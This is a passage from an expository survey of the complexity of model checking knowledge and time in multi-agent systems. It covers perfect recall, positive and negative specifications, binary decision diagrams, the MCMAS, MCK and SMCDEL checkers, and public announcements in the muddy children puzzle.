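An agent never learns if any two runs it can't tell apart at some step stay indistinguishable to it from then on. The observer of the silent system never learns, since it sees p at every step. Card players who look at their own cards and then see nothing more never learn either, even though each has different information. The observers of the flicker and delayed systems do learn.

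Without learning, the nested sets are unnecessary. If agents also count steps, what an agent considers possible depends only on how the system started and how many steps have passed. The program can keep one set of states for each possible starting state and update all of them at every step without looking at observations. Every agent's knowledge set is a union of these sets. All histories of the same length share them, so the program can evaluate any nest of knowledge operators, and even common knowledge. This takes the problem from undecidable to PSPACE. But hardly any communication protocol satisfies the no-learning assumption, because an agent that receives a message with news in it has learned something.

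Bozzelli and colleagues left two questions open. One is the exact complexity of branching time with a clock, which lies between the polynomial hierarchy and PSPACE. The other is the complexity for agents that never learn but have asynchronous perfect recall. Two histories that agent a can't tell apart may then contain different numbers of observations for agent b, so the shortcut fails. Without common knowledge, the best upper bound is the tower from the general case. With common knowledge, nobody knows whether the problem is decidable. Neither question seems to have been settled since.

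### Formulas about the past

Many practical questions have agent alternation depth 1. An observer a can detect every fault if "whenever a fault occurs, a eventually knows that a fault has occurred" holds, and a secret is safe from a if "a never knows that the secret event has occurred" holds. With several observers receiving different signals, one can require that at least one of them eventually knows of the fault, which doesn't nest their knowledge either. Bollig points out that a program can settle such questions before the system runs, while the detector itself processes observations during the run.

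The knowledge sets defined above can't always handle these formulas, because the formulas are about past events. In an example from Bollig and colleagues, a system can reach the same final state by three routes. On the first, p happens unseen at the first step. On the second, p doesn't happen. On the third, p happens together with a signal r that agent a can see. In every case, a's knowledge set contains only the final state. But if a saw r, it knows that p has happened, and if it saw nothing, it doesn't know whether p has happened.

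The observer therefore has to keep a set of pairs, each made up of a state and a record of the past events that matter for the formula. In the delayed system this was unnecessary because the observer could tell from the state whether a fault had occurred. A formula with many past operators may need exponentially many different records, so a single set can take exponential memory. Bollig and colleagues prove that model checking at agent alternation depth 1 is EXPSPACE-complete with past operators and PSPACE-complete without them. With past operators, the problem is EXPSPACE-hard even for one agent and one knowledge operator.

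Their lower bound again uses tilings, with rows of width 2^m. The system places two marks in the grid that agent a cannot see, so the formula "a knows that if the marks are on vertical neighbours, the colours match" covers every placement of them. The past operators compare the two marks' addresses. Bozzelli and colleagues needed a second agent for this comparison.

The logic also has time limits such as "within D steps", with D written in binary. These don't raise the complexity of model checking if the limit applies to the first time the event happens. Under the more usual reading, where any occurrence within the limit counts, model checking is EXPSPACE-complete even without knowledge operators. Bollig and colleagues conjecture that adding past operators and knowledge at agent alternation depth 1 would raise this to 2-EXPSPACE. They leave open how past operators affect the complexity when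 nested knowledge operators switch between agents.

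## Is it cheaper to verify that agents have knowledge or that they lack it?

The claims "whenever a fault has occurred, a knows it" and "a never knows that the secret event has occurred" both have agent alternation depth 1. If agents have no memory, the two claims also take the same amount of computation to check, because one labelling pass decides both. If agents remember everything they have observed, verifying that they have knowledge usually takes much less computation than verifying that they lack it.

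### One observer

Two runs are enough to refute the claim "whenever q is true, a knows p", as for agents without memory, but the runs now have to look the same to a at every step. One run ends where q is true and the other where p is false. A program can search for such a pair by running two copies of the system side by side and keeping only the moves after which a's observations agree. Because it compares the runs step by step, it never has to store a history. A system with N states has N² pairs of states, so an ordinary graph search finds every reachable pair in polynomial time. The claim holds if no reachable pair has q true in the first copy and p false in the second.

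Bollig applies this to diagnosis. The claim "D steps after a fault, a knows that a fault has occurred" fails exactly if some faulty run looks the same to a as some fault-free run up to D steps after the fault. If two such runs look alike for more than N² steps after the fault, some pair of states must occur twice, and the runs can repeat the stretch between them forever. So if an observer always eventually finds out about a fault, it does so within N² steps. This argument fails for the delayed system in the last section only because that system excludes the run in which the signal never changes.

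An observer may also need to know that no fault has occurred. For a single observer, Bollig proves that a system allows detection within D steps exactly if, whenever no fault has occurred, the observer knows that none had occurred up to D steps earlier. The same pair of runs refutes both claims. The claims are no longer equivalent when there are two observers and at least one of them must know. Suppose each fault lights one of two lamps for a single step, and each observer sees only their own lamp. One of them always learns of a fault, but when no fault has occurred, neither can be sure of that, since a fault may have lit the other lamp. A refutation now takes three runs, the actual one and, for each observer, another that looks the same to them. The search is still polynomial.

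Knowing that no fault has occurred is still knowledge, so checking for it is different from checking that an observer lacks knowledge. For "a never knows that the secret event has occurred" to hold, every run with the secret event must look the same to a as some run without it. Checking this is a language-inclusion problem, because every observation sequence that the system can produce with the secret event must also be one it can produce without it. This is difficult because which run without the event matches can depend on what happens later.

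For example, suppose a light stays on for one or more steps and then goes off for good, and a sees only the light. If the secret event has occurred, the light can go off at any time. If not, the system has picked a cycle of 2, 3, 5 or 7 positions at the start, and the light cannot go off after a number of steps divisible by the cycle's length. If it goes off after 4 steps, a can rule out the cycle of 2 but not the others. Only a multiple of 210 rules out all four, so the shortest history from which a can tell that the secret event has occurred has the light on for 210 steps. Adding cycles of 11 and 13 raises this to 30,030 steps, in a system with fewer than 50 states. By contrast, a pair of runs that refutes "whenever q, a knows p" in a system of that size never needs more than 2,500 steps.

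A program therefore has to track all the companions together, as a's knowledge set, instead of following just one. Bollig shows that polynomial memory is still enough, using a search along one path like the one in the last section. He also proves that the problem is PSPACE-hard, using a system like the one with the light but with an arbitrary finite automaton in place of the cycles. The system may show any string of letters followed by an end marker if the secret event has occurred, but only strings that the automaton accepts if it has not. Observer a can never know that the secret event has occurred if and only if the automaton accepts every string, and deciding whether it does is PSPACE-complete.

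### Positive and negative specifications

In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall* (2010), Cohen and Lomuscio showed that this difference persists with any number of agents and any depth of nesting. Their formulas combine knowledge operators, "not", "and" and "or" with the past-time operators "once" (at some point up to now), "always so far" and "one step ago". A formula holds in a system if it is true at every history.

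In a positive specification, all the knowledge operators are K_a, and negation applies only to basic facts. A negative specification has the same limit on negation but uses only the possibility operators M_a. "Whenever q, a knows p" is positive, since it amounts to ¬q ∨ K_a p. "a never knows p" is negative, since ¬K_a p is the same as M_a ¬p. Negating a specification of either kind and moving the negation inwards gives one of the other kind.

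Let N be the number of states and L the length of the formula, not counting negations.

| Specification | Upper bound on the time |
|---|---|
| Positive | N^(2L) |
| Negative | 2^(2·N^(L+1)) |
| Any formula | the square of a tower of h exponentials with N^(L+h) at the top |

Here h is the negated formula's negation alternation depth, which the next part defines. The time is polynomial in the size of the system for a fixed positive specification, however deeply its knowledge operators are nested, and exponential for a fixed negative one. The algorithms that Cohen and Lomuscio set out to improve used a new layer of knowledge sets for each nested knowledge operator, so their running time was a tower of exponentials as high as the nesting depth.

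### Where the subset construction comes in

For each formula, Cohen and Lomuscio build a finite automaton that reads a history state by state and accepts it if the formula is true there. They start with the innermost subformulas and work outward. To check a specification, they build the automaton for its negation and test whether it accepts anything.

- For a basic fact p, the automaton follows the system and accepts if p is true in the current state. It has about N locations. (A location is a state of the automaton.)
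- For M_a φ, the automaton for φ may read, in place of each state, any state that a cannot tell from it. It then accepts a history if φ is true at some history that looks the same to a. Running it alongside the system excludes sequences of states that the system cannot produce, and this multiplies the number of locations by N.
- For "and" and "or", two automata run side by side. "Once" needs one extra bit, to record whether the formula inside has been true yet.
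- For ¬φ, swapping the accepting and non-accepting locations is sometimes enough, but sometimes a subset construction has to come first.

The positive specification K_a K_b p, written with possibility operators, is ¬M_a ¬¬M_b ¬p. The two middle negations cancel, so the negated specification is M_a M_b ¬p. The automaton for ¬p has about N locations, the one for M_b ¬p has about N², and the one for M_a M_b ¬p has about N³. Each location of the last automaton is a triple of states, one from each of the three runs needed to refute "always, a knows that b knows p". Each further K operator adds one run and one factor of N, whether or not the agents alternate.

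Negation is harder because an automaton with possibility operators can have several runs on the same history. Suppose agent a considers two histories possible, and p is true in one and false in the other. The automaton for M_a p then has an accepting run and a non-accepting run, so it correctly accepts. If we swap the accepting and non-accepting locations to get ¬M_a p, it still accepts, through the other run. The result is an automaton for M_a ¬p, "a considers it possible that p is false", instead of ¬M_a p, "a knows that p is false".

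The solution is to determinise the automaton before negating it. The new automaton tracks the set of locations the old one could be in, and for M_a p this set is in effect a's knowledge set. For ¬M_a p, it accepts if no location in the set is accepting. An automaton with m locations can have 2^m such sets, so determinising it can make it exponentially larger. The new automaton has only one run per history, so further negations only require swapping accepting and non-accepting locations, until another possibility operator is added. Cohen and Lomuscio therefore use this subset construction "only when needed".

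The negation alternation depth counts these steps. Working outwards through a formula, it goes up by one whenever a negation applies to a subformula with a possibility operator that is not yet inside a negation. The depth of M_a M_b ¬p is 0, because its only negation is on a basic fact. To check the negative specification M_a ¬p, "a never knows p", the program must build the automaton for its negation, ¬M_a ¬p, a formula of depth 1. The negation of M_a M_b ¬p also has depth 1, as does the negation of a longer nest of possibility operators, because one negation in front of the whole nest takes one subset construction.

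### A message that may arrive one step late

In Cohen and Lomuscio's running example, sender a holds a bit, 0 or 1, for one or more steps and then sends it to receiver b. The bit arrives either at once or one step later. Each agent sees only whether it holds the bit and, if so, the bit's value.

Suppose b first holds the bit at step 6. Then a sent it at step 5 or step 6. If a sent it at step 6, then as far as a knows, it might not arrive until step 7. So at step 6, b does not know that a knows the bit has arrived. By step 7 it must have arrived in either case, so a knows that b has it, and b knows that a knows.

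At the next level, the receiver has to allow for the bit arriving at step 7. If it arrived then, the receiver would consider it possible that a sent it at step 7, and a would then consider it possible that the bit arrives at step 8.

| Claim about b holding the bit | Latest arrival to allow for | True from |
|---|---|---|
| b holds it | step 6 | step 6 |
| b knows that a knows it | step 7 | step 7 |
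| b knows that a knows that b knows that a knows it | step 8 | step 8 |
| (K_b K_a)^n, the same pattern n times | step 6 + n | step 6 + n |

Once b has held the bit for n steps, and no sooner, n levels of "b knows that a knows" are true.

The specification "if b has held the bit for n steps, then (K_b K_a)^n holds" is positive and has length 3n + 3. The system has six states, three for each value of the bit. For n = 2, the bound is 6^18, or about 10^14 steps. According to Cohen and Lomuscio, the earlier algorithms need a model of size at least 2^(2^(2^64)), a tower of four exponentials with 6 at the top.

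The converse, "if (K_b K_a)^n holds, then b has held the bit for n steps", is negative. Verifying it requires a chain of look-alike histories for every history in which b has held the bit for less than n steps. For n = 1, a person can describe the chain once for all cases. The bit arrived in the same step that a sent it, and a cannot tell this history from one in which the bit is still on its way. The general method determinises instead of looking for such a pattern. Its bound for n = 1 is 2^559,872, far above the tower bound of 2^64 for a system this small. For this formula, the new bound is lower than the tower bound only for systems with at least 38 states.

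Even the bound for positive specifications is often far too high, because the exponent of N grows with every symbol in the formula, while each "one step ago" adds only a little to the search. In a system with a thousand states, the formula "if a fault occurred ten steps ago, a knows that a fault has occurred" has length 15, so the bound is 1000^30, or 10^90. The search for a pair of runs covers only about ten million combinations of two states and a step count.

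### Two ways to count alternations

Agent alternation depth is the number of switches between agents, and negation alternation depth is the number of negations that force a subset construction. The table compares the two depths for claims that must hold at every history.

| Claim | Agent alternation depth | Subset constructions needed |
|---|---|---|
| K_a p | 1 | 0 |
| ¬K_a p | 1 | 1 |
| (K_a K_b)^n p | 2n | 0 |
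| ¬(K_a K_b)^n p | 2n | 1 |
| K_a ¬K_b p | 2 | 1 |
| K_a ¬K_b ¬K_a p | 3 | 2 |

The formula (K_a K_b)^n p has negation alternation depth 1 and agent alternation depth 2n. The table shows a negation alternation depth of 0 because the program builds the automaton for the negated formula, in which the outer negation cancels.

Neither agent alternation depth nor the number of subset constructions is always the smaller measure. K_a ¬K_a ¬K_a p has agent alternation depth 1, so polynomial memory is enough to check it, but Cohen and Lomuscio's construction uses two subset constructions. We can avoid both here by simplifying the formula, because agents know what they don't know. Some claims outside the strict definition of a positive specification also need no subset construction. For example, "a knows that a fault has occurred" contains "once", which the definition excludes. But negating "once,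 a fault" takes only a swap, since there is no possibility operator inside, and the bound N^(2L) still applies.

Security requirements often combine claims about knowledge with claims about ignorance. In the dining cryptographers protocol, if another diner has paid, diner a must know that one of the others paid but must not know which. A program can check these two parts separately and needs a subset construction only for the part about ignorance. This doesn't work when a claim about ignorance is nested inside a claim about knowledge, as in "a knows that b does not know p".

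### Does this contradict the general lower bounds?

The lower bounds in *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* imply that checking some fixed formula of agent alternation depth 4 takes at least triply exponential memory. (K_a K_b)² p has the same depth, but we can check it in polynomial time. The lower bound applies only to the hardest formulas at each depth, and these are neither positive nor negative. In the proof, what agent 1 has to know depends on a condition about agent 2's knowledge. The formula therefore has the form K_1 (K_2 ψ → χ), which is equivalent to K_1 (¬K_2 ψ ∨ χ) and so has a negated K_2 inside K_1. Each further exponential in the tiling problem adds another condition of this kind, so the number of subset constructions grows with the number of switches between agents.

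Bollig and colleagues' EXPSPACE-hardness result for one agent and one knowledge operator is also consistent with the bounds in N, which are polynomial for positive specifications and exponential for negative ones. Those bounds hold only for a fixed formula, whereas the formulas in the hardness proof get longer as the tiling problem gets wider.

Cohen and Lomuscio prove only upper bounds. For a fixed negative specification, we can say more by combining their construction with Bollig's results. A set of locations takes at most N^L bits, so a program that searches the determinised automaton without writing it down needs only polynomial memory. Bollig's hardness proof uses the same short formula for every system. So checking a fixed negative specification is in PSPACE and can be PSPACE-complete, and unless P = PSPACE, some of these specifications can't be checked in time polynomial in N.

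For positive specifications, the exponent grows with the length of the formula, and some growth is probably unavoidable. Suppose the system secretly picks one of n finite automata and runs it while agent a watches the letters it reads. The disjunction of the n claims "a knows that automaton i is not in an accepting state" is true at every history exactly if no string makes all n automata accept, and deciding that is PSPACE-complete. So even with one agent and no nesting, positive specifications are easy to check only while the formula is short.

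For formulas that mix the two kinds, nobody seems to have shown that the tower must be as high as the negation alternation depth. The general lower bounds use formulas from a language with future operators, so they do not automatically carry over to formulas about the past.

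## What does checking cost when the model is too large to list?

The labelling algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the model, and a model with n yes-or-no facts can have 2^n worlds, which is about a million for 20 facts and about 10^18 for 60. A pack of 52 cards can be dealt to four bridge players in about 5 × 10^28 ways, and each deal is a world. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. Miedema and Gattinger (2023) note in *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles* that models where agents know little tend to be the largest.

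When a model is too large to list, people write a short description that determines its worlds and links, and the checker works from that. It is then natural to measure the input by the length of the description. By that measure the labelling algorithm takes exponential time, because it marks every world and there can be exponentially many of them.

### Describing a model by its parts

One kind of compact description is a concurrent program. Each agent is a small program with its own transitions between local states. Programs that share an action must take it together, while the others stay in their current local states. As before, a global state lists all the local states, and an agent sees only its own.

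The two trains that share a tunnel fit this format. Each train has three local states and the light has two, so the description lists eight local states. They combine into 18 global states, but the system can reach only eight of them. With 20 trains, the description lists 62 local states, but the system can reach 11,534,336 global states.

A knowledge structure describes a model without transitions. Van Benthem, van Eijck and colleagues (2016), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, use this format, which has three parts:

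- a list of variables, each of which is true or false;
- a state law, which is a formula about the variables. The worlds are the combinations of values that satisfy it;
- for each agent, the variables that the agent sees. An agent cannot tell two worlds apart if these variables have the same values in both.

The card game needs nine variables, a1 to c3. Under the state law, each player holds exactly one card and no two players hold the same one. Player a sees a1, a2 and a3. Of the 512 combinations of values, six satisfy the law. With ten players and ten cards there would be 100 variables and 3,628,800 worlds.

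Any two worlds of a knowledge structure differ in at least one variable, so a model in which worlds differ only in their links needs extra variables. In the example where Bob is late for the interview, we can add a variable for "Alice has heard" that only Alice sees. With such additions, every finite model whose links are equivalence relations has an equivalent knowledge structure. For other kinds of links, we can replace the list of variables an agent sees with a formula that is true of exactly the linked pairs of worlds.

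### Decision diagrams

The checker also needs a compact way to store sets of worlds, such as the set where a subformula holds. Most checkers use binary decision diagrams. A diagram starts as a tree that branches on one variable at a time, in a fixed order. Each path ends in 1 if its combination of values belongs to the set and in 0 otherwise. Miedema and Gattinger use the formula q ∧ ¬r, with variables p, q and r, to show how two rules shrink the tree.

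1. If two parts of the tree are identical, keep one copy and send both branches to it. This reduces the tree from seven questions to four.
2. If both answers to a question lead to the same place, remove the question. This removes the question about p, which doesn't matter, and one of the two remaining questions about r. Two questions are left.

For a fixed variable order, each set of worlds has exactly one reduced diagram, so a program can test whether two formulas hold at the same worlds by comparing their diagrams. It can also combine diagrams directly, for instance to get the diagram for φ ∧ ψ from those for φ and ψ.

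A diagram can be much smaller than the list it replaces. The condition "at least 20 of these 40 variables are true" holds for about 619 billion combinations of values, but its diagram has 420 questions, because it only has to track how many variables have been true so far.

The size of the diagram can depend heavily on the order of the variables. Suppose there are 40 variables and the condition is "p₁ and p₂₁ are both true, or p₂ and p₂₂ are, …, or p₂₀ and p₄₀ are". If the diagram tests the variables in numerical order, it needs about two million nodes, because it must record the first 20 values until it reaches their partners. If it tests each pair together, it needs only 40 decision nodes. Sometimes no order helps. Randal Bryant, who introduced the reduced diagrams in 1986, later proved that for one of the output bits of integer multiplication, the diagram is exponentially large in any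 order.

### Knowledge as "for all values"

In a knowledge structure, K_i φ means that for all values of the variables i cannot see, if the state law holds, then φ holds. "For all values of p, φ" is short for "φ with p set to true, and φ with p set to false", which a program can compute from the diagram for φ.

For example, let p mean that a train is in the tunnel and q that the light is red. The law is p → q, since the light is always red when the train is inside but may also be red for other reasons. The driver sees only p, and a signaller outside sees only q.

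| Formula | As a statement about variables | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| the driver knows q | for all q: (p → q) → q | p |
| the signaller knows that the driver doesn't know q | for all p: (p → q) → ¬p | ¬q |

In the first row, the condition holds automatically when q is true and reduces to p when q is false. So the driver knows that the light is red exactly when the train is in the tunnel. The second row uses this result, with ¬p for "the driver doesn't know q". The light is green exactly when the signaller knows that the driver doesn't know it is red.

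The program works outwards from the smallest subformulas, as the labelling algorithm does, but it stores one diagram per subformula instead of a mark for each world. For each K, it removes the variables that the K's agent cannot see. As long as the diagrams stay small, another level of nesting adds little computation. This leaves open whether some method is fast on every input, including those where the diagrams become large.

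### Parallel programs are hard to check even without nesting

In 2006, Lomuscio and Raimondi proved that model checking concurrent programs against CTLK formulas is PSPACE-complete for agents with no memory beyond their local state (*The complexity of model checking concurrent programs against CTLK specifications*).

The proof that polynomial memory is enough uses a procedure that stores only a few global states at a time. For K_i φ, it guesses a state in which agent i has the same local state, confirms that the system can reach it, and checks whether φ fails there. For "on some path, always φ", it follows a path on which φ holds, storing only the current state and a step counter. Once the path has more steps than there are global states, it must have repeated a state, so the system could repeat that loop forever. For 20 trains, a 33-bit counter is enough. Walter Savitch's theorem shows that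 a procedure without guessing needs at most the square of the memory, which is still polynomial.

Temporal operators alone make the problem this hard. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper had already proved that checking CTL, which has no knowledge operators, is PSPACE-complete for concurrent programs, even for a fixed formula. Concurrent programs can simulate a computer, with one program for each memory cell and one for the processor. Checking the formula "on some path, the computation eventually accepts" can then solve any problem that a computer can solve with that much memory. A formula with a single temporal operator is therefore as hard to check as the general case, and nesting knowledge operators doesn't move the problem to a higher complexity class.

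### Knowledge alone is hard when it is nested

This argument doesn't apply to knowledge structures, because they have no transitions. The complexity of checking formulas in them was open until November 2025, when Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues proved in *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* that the problem is PSPACE-complete even for plain epistemic logic, where the only operators are K_i. The same problem is in P when the model is listed.

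Their proof translates quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every p there is a q such that p and q are equal". The structure for this formula has variables p and q and no state law, so all four combinations of their truth values are worlds. Agent 1 sees only q, and agent 2 sees only p.

| World | Agent 1 considers possible | Agent 2 considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| p and q true | both true, only q true | both true, only p true |
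| only p true | only p true, both false | both true, only p true |
| only q true | both true, only q true | only q true, both false |
| both false | only p true, both false | only q true, both false |

The quantified formula translates to K_1 M_2 (p ↔ q), "agent 1 knows that agent 2 considers it possible that p and q are equal". It is true at every world. Agent 1 considers both values of p possible, but agent 2 can't see q, so in either case agent 2 considers it possible that q has the same value as p.

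Swapping the operators gives M_2 K_1 (p ↔ q), which corresponds to "there is a q such that for every p, p and q are equal". The formula is false at every world, because agent 1 always considers both values of p possible and only one of them matches q.

In general, the proof gives each group of quantified variables its own agent, who sees every variable outside that group. "For every" becomes K and "there is" becomes M. The epistemic formula has the same length as the original, and the state law is always true, so the difficulty can't come from a complicated law. Checking knowledge structures is therefore at least as hard as evaluating quantified Boolean formulas, which is PSPACE-complete.

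The difficulty comes from switching between K and M. In K_1 K_2 K_3 φ, where φ has no operators, every step means "for every", so three worlds, one for each operator, are enough to refute the formula even if the model has 2^60 worlds. The same holds for any formula whose operators are all K, with negation only on basic facts, so checking these formulas is in co-NP at any depth. Refuting K_1 M_2 φ requires a world that agent 1 considers possible and a proof that φ fails at every world agent 2 considers possible there. There may be exponentially many of these worlds, and unless NP equals co-NP, there is in general no short proof.

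Each further switch adds an alternation between "for every" and "there is", which moves the problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. The problem stays inside the hierarchy if we limit the number of switches, and is PSPACE-complete if we don't. Most complexity theorists expect the hierarchy to be smaller than PSPACE. On a listed model, a switch takes no more work to check than any other operator.

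With a single agent, nesting doesn't make the check harder, just as on listed models. A program can find the truth value of an innermost K_a ψ with one call to a SAT solver, replace K_a ψ with that value and work outwards, so the problem is in Δ₂ᵖ at any nesting depth.

The check reaches its full difficulty with only two agents, although the published proof uses more. Suppose the variables encode two lists of truth values, where agent 1 cannot see the first and agent 2 cannot see the second. The state law requires one list to be the other with one more entry at the end. The agents can then take turns choosing the next value, and conditions in the formula ensure that the lists only get longer. The state law has a small diagram if the variables of the two lists alternate.

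Claims about strategic ability are even harder to check. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* that, for teams with limited information and no memory, checking ATL formulas on compact descriptions is P^NEXP-complete. P^NEXP is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with calls to a solver for nondeterministic exponential time. On listed models, the same problem is only Δ₂ᵖ-complete.

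### Trading time for memory

Behnke and colleagues show that a procedure that never builds the model needs only polynomial memory. To check K_i φ, the procedure goes through the combinations of values one by one, skips those that break the law or that agent i can rule out, and checks φ at the rest. It stores one combination per level of nesting.

Suppose there are 30 variables and five nested operators, and each agent fails to see ten variables. The procedure that saves memory by discarding its results stores 150 bits for the combinations but may have to check 2^50, or about 10^15, cases. The labelling algorithm would need about 134 megabytes of marks for each subformula and would finish after a few billion steps. The number of variables determines the exponent in the labelling algorithm's running time, and depth only multiplies that time, whereas depth enters the exponent for the memory-saving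 procedure.

Diagrams can combine the advantages of both, but this isn't guaranteed. The condition with the 20 pairs of variables takes only a line to write, yet its diagram is huge if the variables are in the wrong order. Behnke and colleagues point out that the method used in practice therefore doesn't run in polynomial memory.

Behnke and colleagues also compare diagrams with mental programs, which are another compact way to describe an agent's links. A mental program changes the values of variables, linking each world to every world the program can produce from it. For an agent who sees only p, the program sets every other variable to true or false arbitrarily. As an agent sees more, its program gets shorter, while a formula describing the same links gets longer. Behnke and colleagues prove that some short mental programs have only exponentially large diagrams, and they conjecture that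 some small diagrams have only exponentially long mental programs. Their candidate is an agent who considers only the actual world possible if exactly half of the variables are true, and no world possible otherwise. A diagram can count the true variables, but a mental program seems to need extra variables to do so.

### What the checkers accept

| Checker | Description of the model | What agents can remember |
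|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | local states and actions for each agent, with rules for which actions are allowed and how the local state changes | nothing beyond their local state |
| MCK | variables and code for the environment, code for each agent, and a list of the variables each agent observes | nothing, a clock, or everything (with or without counting steps) |
| SMCDEL | variables, a state law and the variables each agent sees | no setting, since there are no transitions |

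MCMAS checks properties involving branching time, knowledge and strategic ability. Model checking its input is PSPACE-complete, because that input can be translated into a concurrent program of about the same size, and vice versa. According to Lomuscio and Raimondi, the tool itself can take exponential time, because its binary decision diagrams can grow exponentially.

MCK accepts fewer formulas as agents remember more. Huang and van der Meyden, in *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, describe the algorithms of the version from November 2010. For agents without memory, that version accepts all combinations of branching time, linear time and knowledge. If agents have a clock or remember everything, it accepts only certain patterns:

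- For a claim about what agents with a clock know after d steps, MCK computes the set of states that are possible after d steps and checks the claim as if this set were the whole model.
- For agents who remember everything and count steps, MCK can check nested knowledge if the formula looks a fixed number of steps ahead. It uses a separate copy of the variables for each moment, so a system with 20 variables and five steps needs 120.
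- For "always φ", where φ is about one agent with perfect recall, MCK lists every knowledge set the agent can have. It stores each set as a diagram, but there may be exponentially many sets in the number of states.

MCK therefore accepts "after five steps, a knows that b knows p" for agents with perfect recall, but not "always, a knows that b knows p". These limits let MCK avoid the undecidable cases and those whose complexity grows as a tower of exponentials, but they also exclude some easier claims. For example, the second formula is a positive specification, which Cohen and Lomuscio's method can check in time polynomial in the number of states.

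SMCDEL checks epistemic logic with events, such as announcements, that change what agents know. Gattinger's project page for the tool, *SMCDEL*, gives an example in which three children can see whether the others are muddy but not whether they are themselves. The file has three variables, a law that is always true, and one line per child for what the child sees. The user can then ask at which worlds a formula is true, or whether it is true at all of them. The ready-made program covers only public announcements and links that are equivalence relations. Anything else requires using SMCDEL as a Haskell library. The library's download page, Hackage's *smcdel* (2024), lists version 1.3.0, from April 2024.

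### How large a problem can they handle?

The size of a diagram can be almost unrelated to the number of worlds. In benchmarks from 2023, Miedema and Gattinger ran the dining cryptographers protocol in SMCDEL with up to 13 diners. Every pair of diners shares a coin in this version, so 13 diners need 78 coins and 92 variables. At the start there are about 4 × 10^24 worlds, but the diagram for the state law has only 29 nodes. After 12 diners have announced what they see, only about 10^21 worlds remain, but the diagram has 53,342 nodes, because it must encode how the announcements have related the values of many coins. The final diagram grows nearly fivefold with every two extra diners.

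Miedema and Gattinger's remedy is a variant called a zero-suppressed diagram, which omits variables that must be false instead of variables that don't matter. This reduces the largest diagram for 13 diners by only about 8 per cent. It works better in a puzzle about two unknown numbers, where very few combinations of values are possible. For sums up to 50, the best variant has on average less than half as many nodes as the ordinary diagram. They compared only sizes, but note that SMCDEL took longer to build the new diagrams than the ordinary ones.

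*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (May 2025) gives more recent figures, from applying MCK to a standard problem in distributed computing. Each agent starts with a preferred value. Some agents may crash, and those that haven't failed must all decide on the same value in the same round. They can decide on a value as soon as it is common knowledge among them that some agent started with it. In each round of the FloodSet protocol, every agent sends everyone all the values it has seen so far. In a second version, agents also count the messages they received in the latest round. The table gives the time MCK took to check when the agents have this common knowledge, if they have a clock and at most one can crash.

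| Agents | FloodSet | FloodSet with a message count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| 3 | 0.15 seconds | 0.29 seconds |
| 4 | 0.67 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| 5 | 6.2 seconds | more than 10 minutes |
| 6 | 73 seconds | more than 10 minutes |

With six agents and two possible crashes, FloodSet also took more than ten minutes. When agents also remembered the previous count, MCK took over four minutes for three agents and didn't finish for four. In earlier tests, many of the unfinished checks ran for up to two days. The paper attributes this partly to the number of messages, which grows with the square of the number of agents, and partly to the diagrams, which can usually handle only 100 to 200 variables.

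A SAT solver did much better on the claims that don't mention knowledge. For a more complicated protocol with five agents and up to four crashes, MCK's SAT-based method checked the purely temporal requirements in about two minutes, whereas the check with knowledge didn't finish even for three agents. Bounded model checking with a SAT solver could not be used for the knowledge claims, because they involve common knowledge and negated knowledge operators.

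Better algorithms can still make a large difference. In an October 2025 comparison, *ATL\*AS* (2025), a checker for strategic claims, ran up to 10,000 times faster than an extension of MCMAS on a scheduling problem. It used smaller automata and a newer method for solving the resulting games. The problem didn't involve knowledge, so the speed-up may not carry over to epistemic formulas.

Checking small instances can still lead to general results. The textbook version of FloodSet waits until round t + 1 if up to t agents may crash. MCK found that with three agents and two possible crashes, the agents have the common knowledge they need one round earlier. This led to the general rule that n agents can decide after n − 1 rounds if t is at least n − 1, and after t + 1 rounds otherwise. MCK confirmed the rule in every case it could finish, and a proof on paper then established it for any number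 of agents.

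## What does checking cost when announcements and private messages change what agents know?

In the systems described so far, the designer fixes in advance which steps are possible and what each agent sees in every state. Dynamic epistemic logic starts with a Kripke model of the present situation and updates it after each event. Its formulas contain operators for events, so they can express statements such as "after a shows b their card, b knows the deal". *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Aucher and Schwarzentruber, 2013) traces the approach to Plaza's 1989 paper on public announcements and to Baltag, Moss and Solecki, who extended it to private events in 1998.

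### Public announcements

A public announcement is a true statement that everyone hears, and it is common knowledge that everyone has heard it. It changes a Kripke model by deleting every world where the statement was false. The formula [ψ!]φ means "if ψ is true, then φ holds after the announcement of ψ".

The standard example is the muddy children puzzle. Three children, a, b and c, all have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks three times whether any of them knows if they are muddy, and each time they all answer at once. The first two times, none of them knows. The third time, all three know that they are muddy.

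We can write a world as three digits, one for each child in the order a, b, c, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. The actual world is 111.

| Announcement | Worlds it deletes | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 8 |
| at least one child is muddy | 000 | 7 |
| no child knows whether they are muddy | 100, 010, 001 | 4 |
| no child knows whether they are muddy | 110, 101, 011 | 1 |

At 100, child a sees two clean foreheads. Once 000 is gone, a would know at 100 that they are muddy, so the children's first answer, that none of them knows, rules out 100, and likewise 010 and 001. At 110, a could not previously rule out 010. Now that 010 is gone, a would know, so the same answer given a second time rules out 110, 101 and 011. The answer deletes different worlds each time because its truth depends on which worlds are left. The second time, it also becomes false once the children hear it,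 because all three then know whether they are muddy.

Each child could see two muddy foreheads, so each already knew what the father told them. They even knew that the others knew it, because every world within two links of 111 has at least one muddy child. But a could not rule out 011, at 011 b could not rule out 001, and at 001 c could not rule out 000. So "a knows that b knows that c knows that someone is muddy" was false. The father's statement makes it true, along with every deeper nest, because it makes the fact common knowledge. Without his statement, no child would know the answer at any of the eight worlds, so the children's answers would delete nothing, however often he asked. (The puzzle assumes that every child can reason three levels deep.)

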